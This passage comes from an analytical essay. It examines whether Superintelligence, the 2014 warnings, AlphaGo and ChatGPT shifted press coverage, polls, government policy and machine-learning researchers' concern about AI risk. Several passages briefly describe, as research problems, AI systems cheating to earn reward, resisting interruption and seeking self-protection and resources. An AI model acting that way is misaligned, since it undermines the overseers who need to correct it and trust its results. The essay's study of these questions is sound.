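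November 2022 came close to being a natural experiment. Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt and his Future Fund collapsed, so organisers lost a major donor in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ahmed had wondered earlier that year whether the community might have dissolved by 2023, but she told Hendrix that the opposite happened. That counts against the idea that the community's growth depended on Bankman-Fried's money. It doesn't show that ChatGPT alone caused the growth, because the other donors, the forums and the student groups were still there when ChatGPT's users came looking for an explanation.

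## Whether the press, the public and governments responded

The longest record of a newspaper's AI coverage does not show a sharp rise after any of the four events. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covers everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million articles. The share of articles about AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence* came out.

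### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz searched the articles and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, they paid three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to rate how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also marked which hopes and concerns the paragraph expressed, using a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. Because a newspaper's size changes, Fast and Horvitz divided the number of AI articles in each year by that year's total number of articles.

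Fast and Horvitz do not know why coverage rose from 2009, but they suggest the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel, which Horvitz had co-chaired, as possible causes. One article from that year describes computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, who were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of control. If this was the story about the panel, it gave readers roughly the opposite impression from the panel's own report, which called such outcomes unlikely.

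Coverage grew without becoming more pessimistic. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period, and worries about jobs and about machines without morals also grew.

The result for loss of control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as a mention if just one of the three workers had ticked the box. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph it counted, and about one in five was wrong. Requiring two ticks removed all the errors but also lost 41% of the genuine mentions, so they kept the one-tick rule. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44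 of the 231 mentions were mistakes.

Careless ticks alone would not produce a rising trend, since they should be about as common in paragraphs from 1988 as in those from 2015. But the tripling is measured against the 1980s, when mentions were very rare, so a few paragraphs more or less from that decade could turn it into a doubling or a quadrupling. It is believable that the worry became more common, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

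Fast and Horvitz publish the yearly figures as curves and do not identify a jump in 2014 or 2015. The warnings did reach the newspaper. A 2015 article explains what led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI from 2010 to 2015. But about eight mentions a year are too few to show the effect of any one event. The study also cannot show whether the AlphaGo match had an effect, because the data stop two months after it.

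To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz used the workers' labels to train a program to recognise worry about loss of control. They ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a check on 100 posts, about 80% of those it flagged did express the worry. The share of such posts followed the same trend as in the newspaper, which makes it less likely that the rise reflects the tastes of a few editors. But the program was trained on the newspaper's wording, so it would most easily find people repeating what they had read there.

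### Press coverage after 2016

Other studies date the surge in coverage later. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several that put its start between 2014 and 2016, which would fit the book, the letter or AlphaGo. One of them, by Brantner and Saurwein, found that about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in 2018, when none of the four events took place. Steady growth would give the same result. If mentions increase by two-thirds every year, the latest year always accounts for about 40% of the total. With growth of that kind, a surge seems to start whenever the numbers become large enough to notice.

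These studies are also less independent of one another than they look, because six of the most comprehensive used the *New York Times* as their main source. Ryazanov and colleagues also report, from a study of American and British outlets, that coverage declined after 2018. If so, the 2019 dispute over GPT-2 took place while press coverage of AI was falling, and it did not reverse the decline.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. Coverage rose tenfold, from a level that was already high by historical standards. They then used a program to label the role AI played in each of 49,120 sentences, such as the subject of a warning. After the release, AI appeared more often in connection with danger, and experts and political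 leaders became more prominent.

They found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. Public searches also rose immediately. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the increase on Google Trends as "several orders of magnitude", which is more than the service can show on its scale of 0 to 100, but the rise was still large and sudden. After AlphaGo's match, the best-documented jump in searches was for the rules of Go.

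Even ChatGPT raised interest in AI far more than it raised concern about losing control of it, and much of the new coverage had nothing to do with superintelligence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, sorts articles by whether their main argument concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. Most articles made no central argument about risk. Articles on short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those on long-term risk, including one that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased more modestly.

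### A poll that seemed to follow AlphaGo

In March 2016 the British Science Association announced that 36% of the public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. A week after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, Conn reported its victory and the poll together as the two important pieces of AI news from the week before. A reader could easily assume that the match had caused the fear, though Conn did not write that.

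The people polled cannot have been reacting to Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) appeared on 11 March, when AlphaGo had won two games and three were still to play. By then the polling company YouGov had collected more than 2,000 answers, and the association had analysed them and sent out a statement. Most of the respondents, and probably all of them, must therefore have answered before the first game on 9 March, though some may have heard in January that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

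An older poll shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In 2015, as Rugg reported in *Survey Says*, almost half of Britons told Sky News they were afraid that robots could wipe out humanity. The lower level of concern in the later poll is more likely to reflect a difference in the questions than a calming effect from AlphaGo.

A survey published after ChatGPT's release can also be mistaken for a reaction to it if the answers were collected earlier. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, came out in June 2023, at the height of the alarm. But the institutes surveyed 4,000 British adults for it in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so the survey records opinion just before the release.

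### Polls that asked the same question twice

Only a few pollsters asked the same question before and after an event. The closest match for the warnings of 2014 is a European Union survey about robots. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 70% of Europeans had a generally positive view of robots in 2012, and 64% did in late 2014. The six-point fall would fit with Musk and Hawking having frightened a few people. But Robohub calls its comparisons very rough, and people can dislike robots because of factory jobs without having thought about superintelligence.

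The Monmouth University Poll questioned 1,005 Americans from 30 March to 2 April 2015, less than three months after the Puerto Rico letter. It repeated a question from 1987 on whether AI would do society more harm than good. The share expecting more harm was 39% in 1987 and 42% in 2015. The share expecting more good fell from 20% to 11%, and most of those people seem to have moved to expecting equal amounts of harm and good. If the events of the previous year had alarmed the American public, the share expecting more harm should have been larger. However, the polls were 28 years apart, and worry could have fallen and risen again in between.

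The poll also asked how worried people were that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. Those who had heard a lot about recent developments were no more worried, at 44%, than those who had heard nothing, at 47%. Graduates were more likely to have heard a lot, and only 28% of them were worried, so one would expect people who had heard a lot to be less worried than average. The warnings may have offset this difference, but only about 120 respondents had heard a lot, which is too few to settle the question.

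Eight years later the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the questions. The share of respondents worried about AI's threat to human existence had risen from 44% to 55%, more than sampling error is likely to explain. The new interviews took place in late January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and 60% of Americans had heard of such products. Some of the increase may date from AlphaGo or GPT-2, but two polls so far apart cannot show how much.

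In British polling, most of the increase came after February 2022. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase...* (2023) reports that 5% included robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. The share rose two points in about six years, a period that included GPT-2's staged release, and then ten points in fifteen months. AI was the only cause on the list to gain in those fifteen months, but it remained well behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%).

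Another YouGov question shows a more gradual rise in concern. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI was 27% in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so a good part of the increase came before ChatGPT. The pandemic may explain some of this earlier increase, since living through an emergency may have made people want more planning for every kind of disaster. Between 2016 and 2022, the idea of AI as a danger may also have become more respectable among people who would not have named it as a likely cause of extinction.

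Polls of Americans on a broader question show the same late jump. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to a Pew Research Center figure in AI Impacts' list of polls. Pew found 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023.

| Question | Before | After | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans with a positive view of robots | 70% (2012) | 64% (late 2014) | Bostrom's book and most of the warnings |
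| Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good (Monmouth University Poll) | 39% (1987) | 42% (2015) | The book, the warnings and the Puerto Rico letter |
| Americans worried about human existence (Monmouth University Poll) | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) | AlphaGo, GPT-2 and ChatGPT |
| Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | 5% (2016) | 7% (February 2022) | GPT-2 |
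| The same question | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) | ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 |
| Americans more concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 52% (August 2023) | ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 |

The British and Pew figures for 2023 were collected after that year's open letters, so they measure a reaction to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it. Among the earlier events, GPT-2 has the clearest result, since the share of Britons who considered AI a likely cause of extinction barely changed. The effect of AlphaGo can hardly be measured because YouGov's series began in the year of the match.

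Worry about jobs barely changed over the same years. In both Monmouth polls, just over 70% of Americans thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy. In 3M's international surveys, described in *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024), 47% of respondents feared losing their jobs to AI in 2022 and 48% did in the winter of 2023–24, though the wording and the list of countries had changed. People had taken the threat to jobs for granted for years, but many first encountered the idea of a threat to human existence in 2023.

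In separate polls from 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and Quinnipiac University found that 54% thought AI would threaten humanity. The Hill reported the Quinnipiac result in *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The eight-point gap is nearly as large as the change Monmouth found over eight years, and it probably comes mostly from how the questions were worded.

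### Washington and Westminster in 2016

Governments began to ask about advanced AI in the spring of 2016, soon after AlphaGo's match. In May the White House announced a series of workshops, including one in June on safety and control. It then invited public comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints excerpts that show which events people in the field thought officials had noticed.

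The AAAI said that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book" and as repeated in the media by prominent people from other fields. It added that AlphaGo and similar successes had given people the false impression that machines had general intelligence. Another professional body blamed "celebrity non-experts" for the public's fears. Both wanted officials to worry less about superintelligence, so they had no reason to flatter Bostrom or Musk. Their complaints are good evidence that the book and the warnings had become part of the policy debate. The AAAI nevertheless asked for money to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering".

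Bostrom's institute sent the White House four "shovel ready" research topics, any of which a research agency could have funded: how to supervise a learning system when human feedback is scarce, how to keep it from resisting interruption, how to stop it from earning its reward by cheating, and how to infer what people want from their behaviour. Three years earlier, people who feared loss of control had offered governments almost nothing they could use.

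The National Science and Technology Council published the government's conclusions on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. The council agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away.

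Of the four candidate events, the 2014 warnings are the most likely to be reflected in that discussion. The council attributes the recent prominence of these fears to "pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", whom it does not name. President Obama was more specific in an interview with *Wired* that autumn, saying "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". He thought it prudent to look out for signs of general intelligence, but he expected people to see it coming over several decades. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. Musk had got the president's attention, but the result was only a few paragraphs of discussion, with no programme.

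AlphaGo's influence in Washington is harder to see. The White House announced its workshops two months after the match, but the council's short history of AI dates the current wave of progress to about 2010 and attributes it to more data, better methods and faster computers. Its examples include Deep Blue, the quiz-playing computer Watson and falling error rates in image recognition, but not AlphaGo.

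In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day. The report calls AlphaGo's success "a watershed moment" on its first page of argument. The committee had opened its inquiry in March, the month of the match, but says it did so because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when asked.

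The match did affect what the committee discussed. The committee used AlphaGo's strange move, which commentators took for a malfunction, as one example of a decision that a machine cannot explain. The Royal Society (2016) had told the committee in April that AlphaGo had "no doubt" helped to draw recent attention to AI. The committee also quoted the 2014 article in which Hawking and his co-authors warned against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. Its report is the only one of these official documents that directly cites two of the candidate events.

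The report's recommendations were mild. The committee thought it was too early for rules covering the whole field and asked for a standing commission on AI. Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute had jointly suggested a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation, and the charity Nesta had made a similar proposal. The safety chapter mainly covers checking that systems work as intended, though it mentions "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and work at DeepMind and Oxford on how to interrupt a machine without teaching it to resist interruption.

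### From 2018 to 2021

Official scepticism lasted for several more years. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". *Scary Robots*, a study of British attitudes, quotes this judgment with approval. AlphaGo had impressed the governments of South Korea and China most, and both had responded with plans to build more AI.

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 stated that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, and that such concern was not confined to the fringes of the field. Five years earlier, officials in Washington had thought the same concern should hardly affect policy. The strategy came out two and a half years after GPT-2's announcement and fourteen months before ChatGPT. A change at such a quiet time fits the view that persistent specialists persuade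 officials gradually. But the discussion of this risk took up only a sentence or two of a long document about economic growth, and the strategy created no institution to deal with it.

### What a large response looked like

The earlier responses were small compared with those of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. YouGov reports that Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher who had given evidence to the Commons committee in 2016, thought the statement was new because its signatories were more eminent than those of most earlier warnings and clearly considered AI a threat to humanity's existence. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied within days that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

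In November Sunak hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where signatories including the United States and China declared that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week, whose staff would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The White House had argued in 2016 that governments should do almost the same things whether or not the long-term fears were justified. The institutes no longer fitted that argument, because a government that thought the fears were baseless would have had little reason to fund such tests.

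Some of this may have depended on earlier work. A witness from Bostrom's institute had told the Commons committee in 2016 that Britain led the world in studying these questions, and when Sunak wanted advice he could find British specialists who had studied them for years. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was no longer empty. But those specialists had been available since the mid-2010s, and no government had built an institution around their concerns until ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

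The summit had little effect on what Britons first associated with AI. In the week it took place, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons said AI made them think first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought of jobs and everyday life. The figures had been almost the same earlier in the year. The government had evidently taken up a danger that most voters considered secondary. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, which suggests that official concern had cooled somewhat.

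By mid-2026 the British public was uneasy about AI, mostly for economic reasons. A survey by King's College London found that 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment and 22% thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* also reports that 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% considered it positive for humanity. These answers can't be used to extend YouGov's series on extinction, because people who fear AI may be thinking only of their wages in the next year.

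## Whether machine learning researchers changed their minds

Machine learning researchers became more concerned about AI safety after 2016, and most of the change measured in surveys came before ChatGPT. In mid-2016, about half of them wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By the summer of 2022, more than two-thirds did, and the share was about the same in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

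Before these surveys, people who disagreed about what researchers thought often argued with lists of names. The writer Ramez Naam listed AI researchers who were not worried, and Scott Alexander responded with a list of worried ones in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Everyone on Alexander's list had made several strong statements on the subject and was either a full professor with highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. The list showed that some eminent researchers were worried, but not how many others agreed with them. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace wrote that it was hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

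### Four surveys

In May 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They offered payment and did not reveal the survey's topic, so that people with strong opinions would have no special reason to take part. Three later surveys used much the same method.

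| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies | Wanted more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 49% |
| 2019 | 16 September to 13 October | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 68% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 69% |
| 2023 | October | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, which also covered publication norms. The figures for 2022 come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the last round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added authors from four more conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). These added authors' opinions were very similar to those of the NeurIPS and ICML authors.

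Each respondent to AI Impacts' three surveys saw a random selection of the questions, so the question about prioritizing AI safety research had far fewer respondents than the full surveys: 167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. Support rose 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the rise is too large to be chance. It rose one point between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of about six. Support could have fallen slightly or grown by several points after ChatGPT's release, but it did not jump as it had between 2016 and 2022.

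Most people invited to take the surveys did not respond. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had been cited less. In 2019, doctoral students were also more likely to respond. If younger researchers worry more about AI, all the surveys overstate the concern, but the rise between them could still be real. The 2016 team was not neutral either, as it thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work and the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's own institute for supporting it. Those connections may have influenced the choice of questions, but they can hardly explain why people answered the same question differently six years later.

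In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents read that AI safety research meant any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their abilities. The examples given were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and working out policies to maximise AI's public benefits. Respondents then said whether society should prioritise such research much less, less, about the same, more or much more than it did then. In 2023, half of them also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference.

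Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety differently in 2019, after consulting researchers in the field. They described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and their examples did not include existential risk. A researcher could easily ask for more of this work to reduce image classifiers' mistakes, without being concerned about extinction. Zhang and colleagues warn that the change in definition may account for some of the growth since 2016.

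The change in definition can't explain the whole rise, because AI Impacts went back to the old definition in 2022 and still found 69%. But it makes the rise hard to date. If people answered the same way under both definitions, almost all of the rise had happened by October 2019. If the newer definition drew more support, much of the rise could have come in the following three years.

The latest round in the series is from 2023, so the series cannot show how researchers reacted to the much more capable systems that followed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still had no newer results to report when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* appeared in a journal in October 2025.

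### Three figures for 2016

Sources give the 2016 result as 47%, 48% or 49%. Zhang and colleagues cite 47%, the sum of 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more" in a table in the original paper. The paper's main text gives 48%. Rounding could explain the difference, since 35.4% and 12.4%, for example, would add up to 47.8%.

The 49% figure for 2016 comes from AI Impacts' later comparison with 2022, which still has 35% for "more" but has 14% for "much more" instead of 12%. Rounding can't explain that difference, so AI Impacts must have counted the answers slightly differently the second time. It doesn't explain how, although the team did improve its data cleaning between surveys. With 167 respondents, the gap between 47% and 49% is about three people. The 2022 figure also varies slightly, from 69% on AI Impacts' website to 68% in the journal. These differences don't affect the conclusion, but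 comparing the lowest figure for 2016 with the highest for 2022 adds two points to the rise.

### What the rise could be due to

The 2016 survey began seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, sixteen months after the Puerto Rico conference and almost two years after *Superintelligence* came out. It therefore provides no baseline from before these events. The share of researchers who wanted more safety research may have risen from, say, 30% in 2013 to 49% because of the three events, or it may have been 49% already. The events could have caused the rise after 2016 only through delayed effects, for example if students who read Bostrom's book in 2015 were publishing at NeurIPS by 2021.

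GPT-2 is the only candidate that falls between the first survey and the second. OpenAI had released a half-size version of GPT-2 by the time Zhang and colleagues sent out their questions, and it released the full model a few weeks after they finished. But AlphaGo Zero, the Asilomar principles and new safety workshops also appeared in those years, and GPT-3 had been released by 2022. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's work on image recognition for the American military. Any of these could have persuaded a researcher that the field should pay more attention to risk, and the respondents did not say what had influenced them.

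ChatGPT is the easiest to rule out as a cause of the rise in support for safety research. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the rise on 4 August, almost four months before ChatGPT was released to the public.

The surveys also can't show that individual researchers changed their minds, because the field's membership had changed. The typical respondent in 2016 had worked in their area for only six years, and many of the 2022 respondents must have been students or schoolchildren in 2016. If a quarter of the 2022 respondents had already been publishing in 2016, and 49% of that group still wanted more safety research, then support from about 76% of the newcomers would bring the overall figure to 69% without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to answer again in 2022 so that it could compare the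 same people over time, but its results page gives no separate figures for them.

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted "much more" safety research rose from 14% to 33%, while the share answering "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The other shares hardly changed. "More" stayed at 35%, and the share who wanted less safety research went from 13% to 11%.

### How a flat answer can hide a change

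Respondents compared the priority they wanted with the priority they thought safety research already had. If both rise together, the answers stay the same. Suppose that five researchers each have a view on the share of AI research that should go to safety, and that the actual share doubles from 2% to 4% between two surveys. The figures are invented:

| | Shares that the five want | Actual share | Want more |
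|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% | 2% | 4 of 5 |
| Second survey, if nobody changes their mind | 1%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% | 4% | 2 of 5 |
| Second survey, if everyone wants twice as much | 2%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 16% | 4% | 4 of 5 |

In this example, all five researchers doubled the amount they wanted, but the existing amount also rose, so four out of five wanted "more" both times. A survey would seem to show that opinion had not changed. If each researcher had still wanted the same amount as before, support for "more" would have halved.

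By October 2023, two open letters had made AI risk widely known, and governments were discussing regulation. A researcher who thought in 2022 that society was neglecting safety could reasonably have decided by then that it was getting enough attention. But 70% of the researchers surveyed still wanted more attention for safety, which suggests that many had raised their expectations. Similarly, the 20-point rise in that share before ChatGPT probably understates how much researchers' views changed, because safety research grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022.

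Nobody knows how much priority respondents thought safety research already had. Few machine learning researchers follow the budgets of safety groups. AI research as a whole was also growing very fast, so safety's share of it may not have increased much. Answers to the question on priority therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT made researchers more concerned. Questions that do not depend on the current level of priority are better evidence.

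### Questions about the danger itself

AI Impacts asked several such questions in all three of its surveys. Some were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it turns out extremely badly, for example human extinction (mean) | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| The same (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
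| Chance that it turns out extremely well (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which it has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Consider Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Consider it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The mean and median in the first two rows behave differently because a few high estimates can raise a mean. If ten people in a group of 100 raise their estimate from 5% to 55%, the mean goes up by five points and the median does not change. The rise in the mean before 2022 could reflect a larger minority of very worried researchers, while the typical researcher's estimate stayed at 5%. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at zero.

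After ChatGPT, the mean fell back to 9%, and the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. This drop may be partly due to the question itself, because questions that referred directly to extinction or permanent disempowerment gave almost the same results in both years. Researchers' mean estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause such an outcome was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and their mean estimate of the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it was 20.5% in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023. Estimates of the danger therefore fell or stayed about level, and none of these questions shows a rise that the priority question might have concealed.

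The question about Russell's problem comes closest to measuring concern about loss of control. It quotes a comment Stuart Russell wrote in 2014, in the same *Edge* discussion as Jaron Lanier's essay. Russell argues that when a machine's objective depends on only some of the things people care about, *k* variables out of *n*, the machine will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose a company scores a delivery robot only on speed. The robot will cross a flower bed to save a second, because flowers do not count towards its score. The more capable the machine, the more thoroughly it exploits whatever its designers left out. As Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His comment also includes Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources.

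The share of respondents who placed loss of control among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% in 2016 to 21% in 2022. The share who thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems rose from 8% to 27%. These answers are better evidence than the priority question that researchers had become more persuaded by the argument about loss of control itself, and not just more concerned about reliability in general. ChatGPT does not seem to have made the argument more persuasive, since the share who considered the problem at least very important fell slightly in 2023.

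In the table, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, when most signs of concern were rising. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved thirteen years earlier, but concern did not grow. ChatGPT and the other advances of that year evidently changed what researchers expected machines to do and when. The earlier rise in concern must have come from something other than a belief that such machines would arrive sooner. This counts against the simplest version of the view that technical progress made researchers worry, although progress could also have worried them by showing how strangely real systems can behave.

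Researchers worried more about false information and deliberate misuse than about loss of control. In 2023 the respondents rated eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. 86% thought that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. When the team ranked the problems by how many people chose "extreme concern", powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions came second to last. Many researchers evidently wanted more work on safety, but more than half of the respondents thought that people's fears about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

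### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016, Oren Etzioni tried to settle what experts think by polling fellows of the AAAI, whom the association selects as distinguished researchers. He asked only when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied, 41% of those asked. According to AI Impacts, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and his article in *MIT Technology Review* was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

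The same magazine published a reply from Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had helped to run the 2016 survey. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the best-known researchers worried about AI, but Etzioni's interpretation counted him as unworried because he had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. They compared this reasoning to arguing that people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

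Dafoe and Russell were right that when a machine will arrive and what it will do are separate questions. Respondents to the 2016 survey put high-level machine intelligence about 45 years away, but still gave a median chance of 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction. Etzioni's result still matters because, if a quarter of distinguished AI researchers thought that superintelligence would never come, a good part of the profession's elite had not accepted even the first step of Bostrom's argument. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed that scientists should judge the risk by data. He also apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

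The closest thing to a baseline from before 2014, also raised in the exchange, is a survey of four groups of experts that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the respondents in that group saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or extremely badly. In the 2016 survey, the medians were 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. The two surveys used different definitions and questioned different people, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the book, the conference or AlphaGo had made the typical researcher much more pessimistic.

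### What researchers remember

David Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups then working on deep learning, and he was already afraid that AI might wipe out humanity. In *Diary of a doomer* (2026), he writes that he expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to look forward to machines replacing people, or not to have thought about it, and he found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a colleague asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

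He says *Superintelligence* started the real discussion without persuading anyone. In his account, the press coverage annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. The book's admirers usually describe its influence differently. His account fits the complaints about Bostrom and "celebrity non-experts" that professional bodies sent to the White House in 2016.

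Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, at first said that people with such fears "read too much science fiction". He played down the danger in a radio appearance, then sent the group a link to it, along with an article criticising the Puerto Rico letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and an argument of 66 emails followed, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio had signed the letter himself, which is another reason not to treat signatures on it as evidence of fear.

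Krueger recalls that Russell's support counted for no more than a philosopher's among the people he knew. They dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning approaches older than machine learning, which had been on the rise since the 1990s. He could therefore seem like an outsider to the researchers whose work mattered most, even though he had co-written the standard textbook. They listened more to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who all played down the risk in those years.

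Krueger recalls that by about 2016, researchers had mostly stopped mocking concern about advanced AI and were polite about it instead. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Bengio had come to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should study it, but that other problems were more pressing.

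Krueger campaigns on the issue and is unusually pessimistic. He told an interviewer in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (Mattila) that human extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course. He is also recalling events from a decade ago with knowledge of everything that has happened since. But he reproduces one of his emails from the time, and the 2016 survey independently supports his description of the mood. In that survey, 70% of researchers thought that Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. Most researchers seem to have held a position close to Bengio's. If the Montreal group was typical, this was a real change from laughing at Krueger in a bar, but few researchers would have changed their work because of it.

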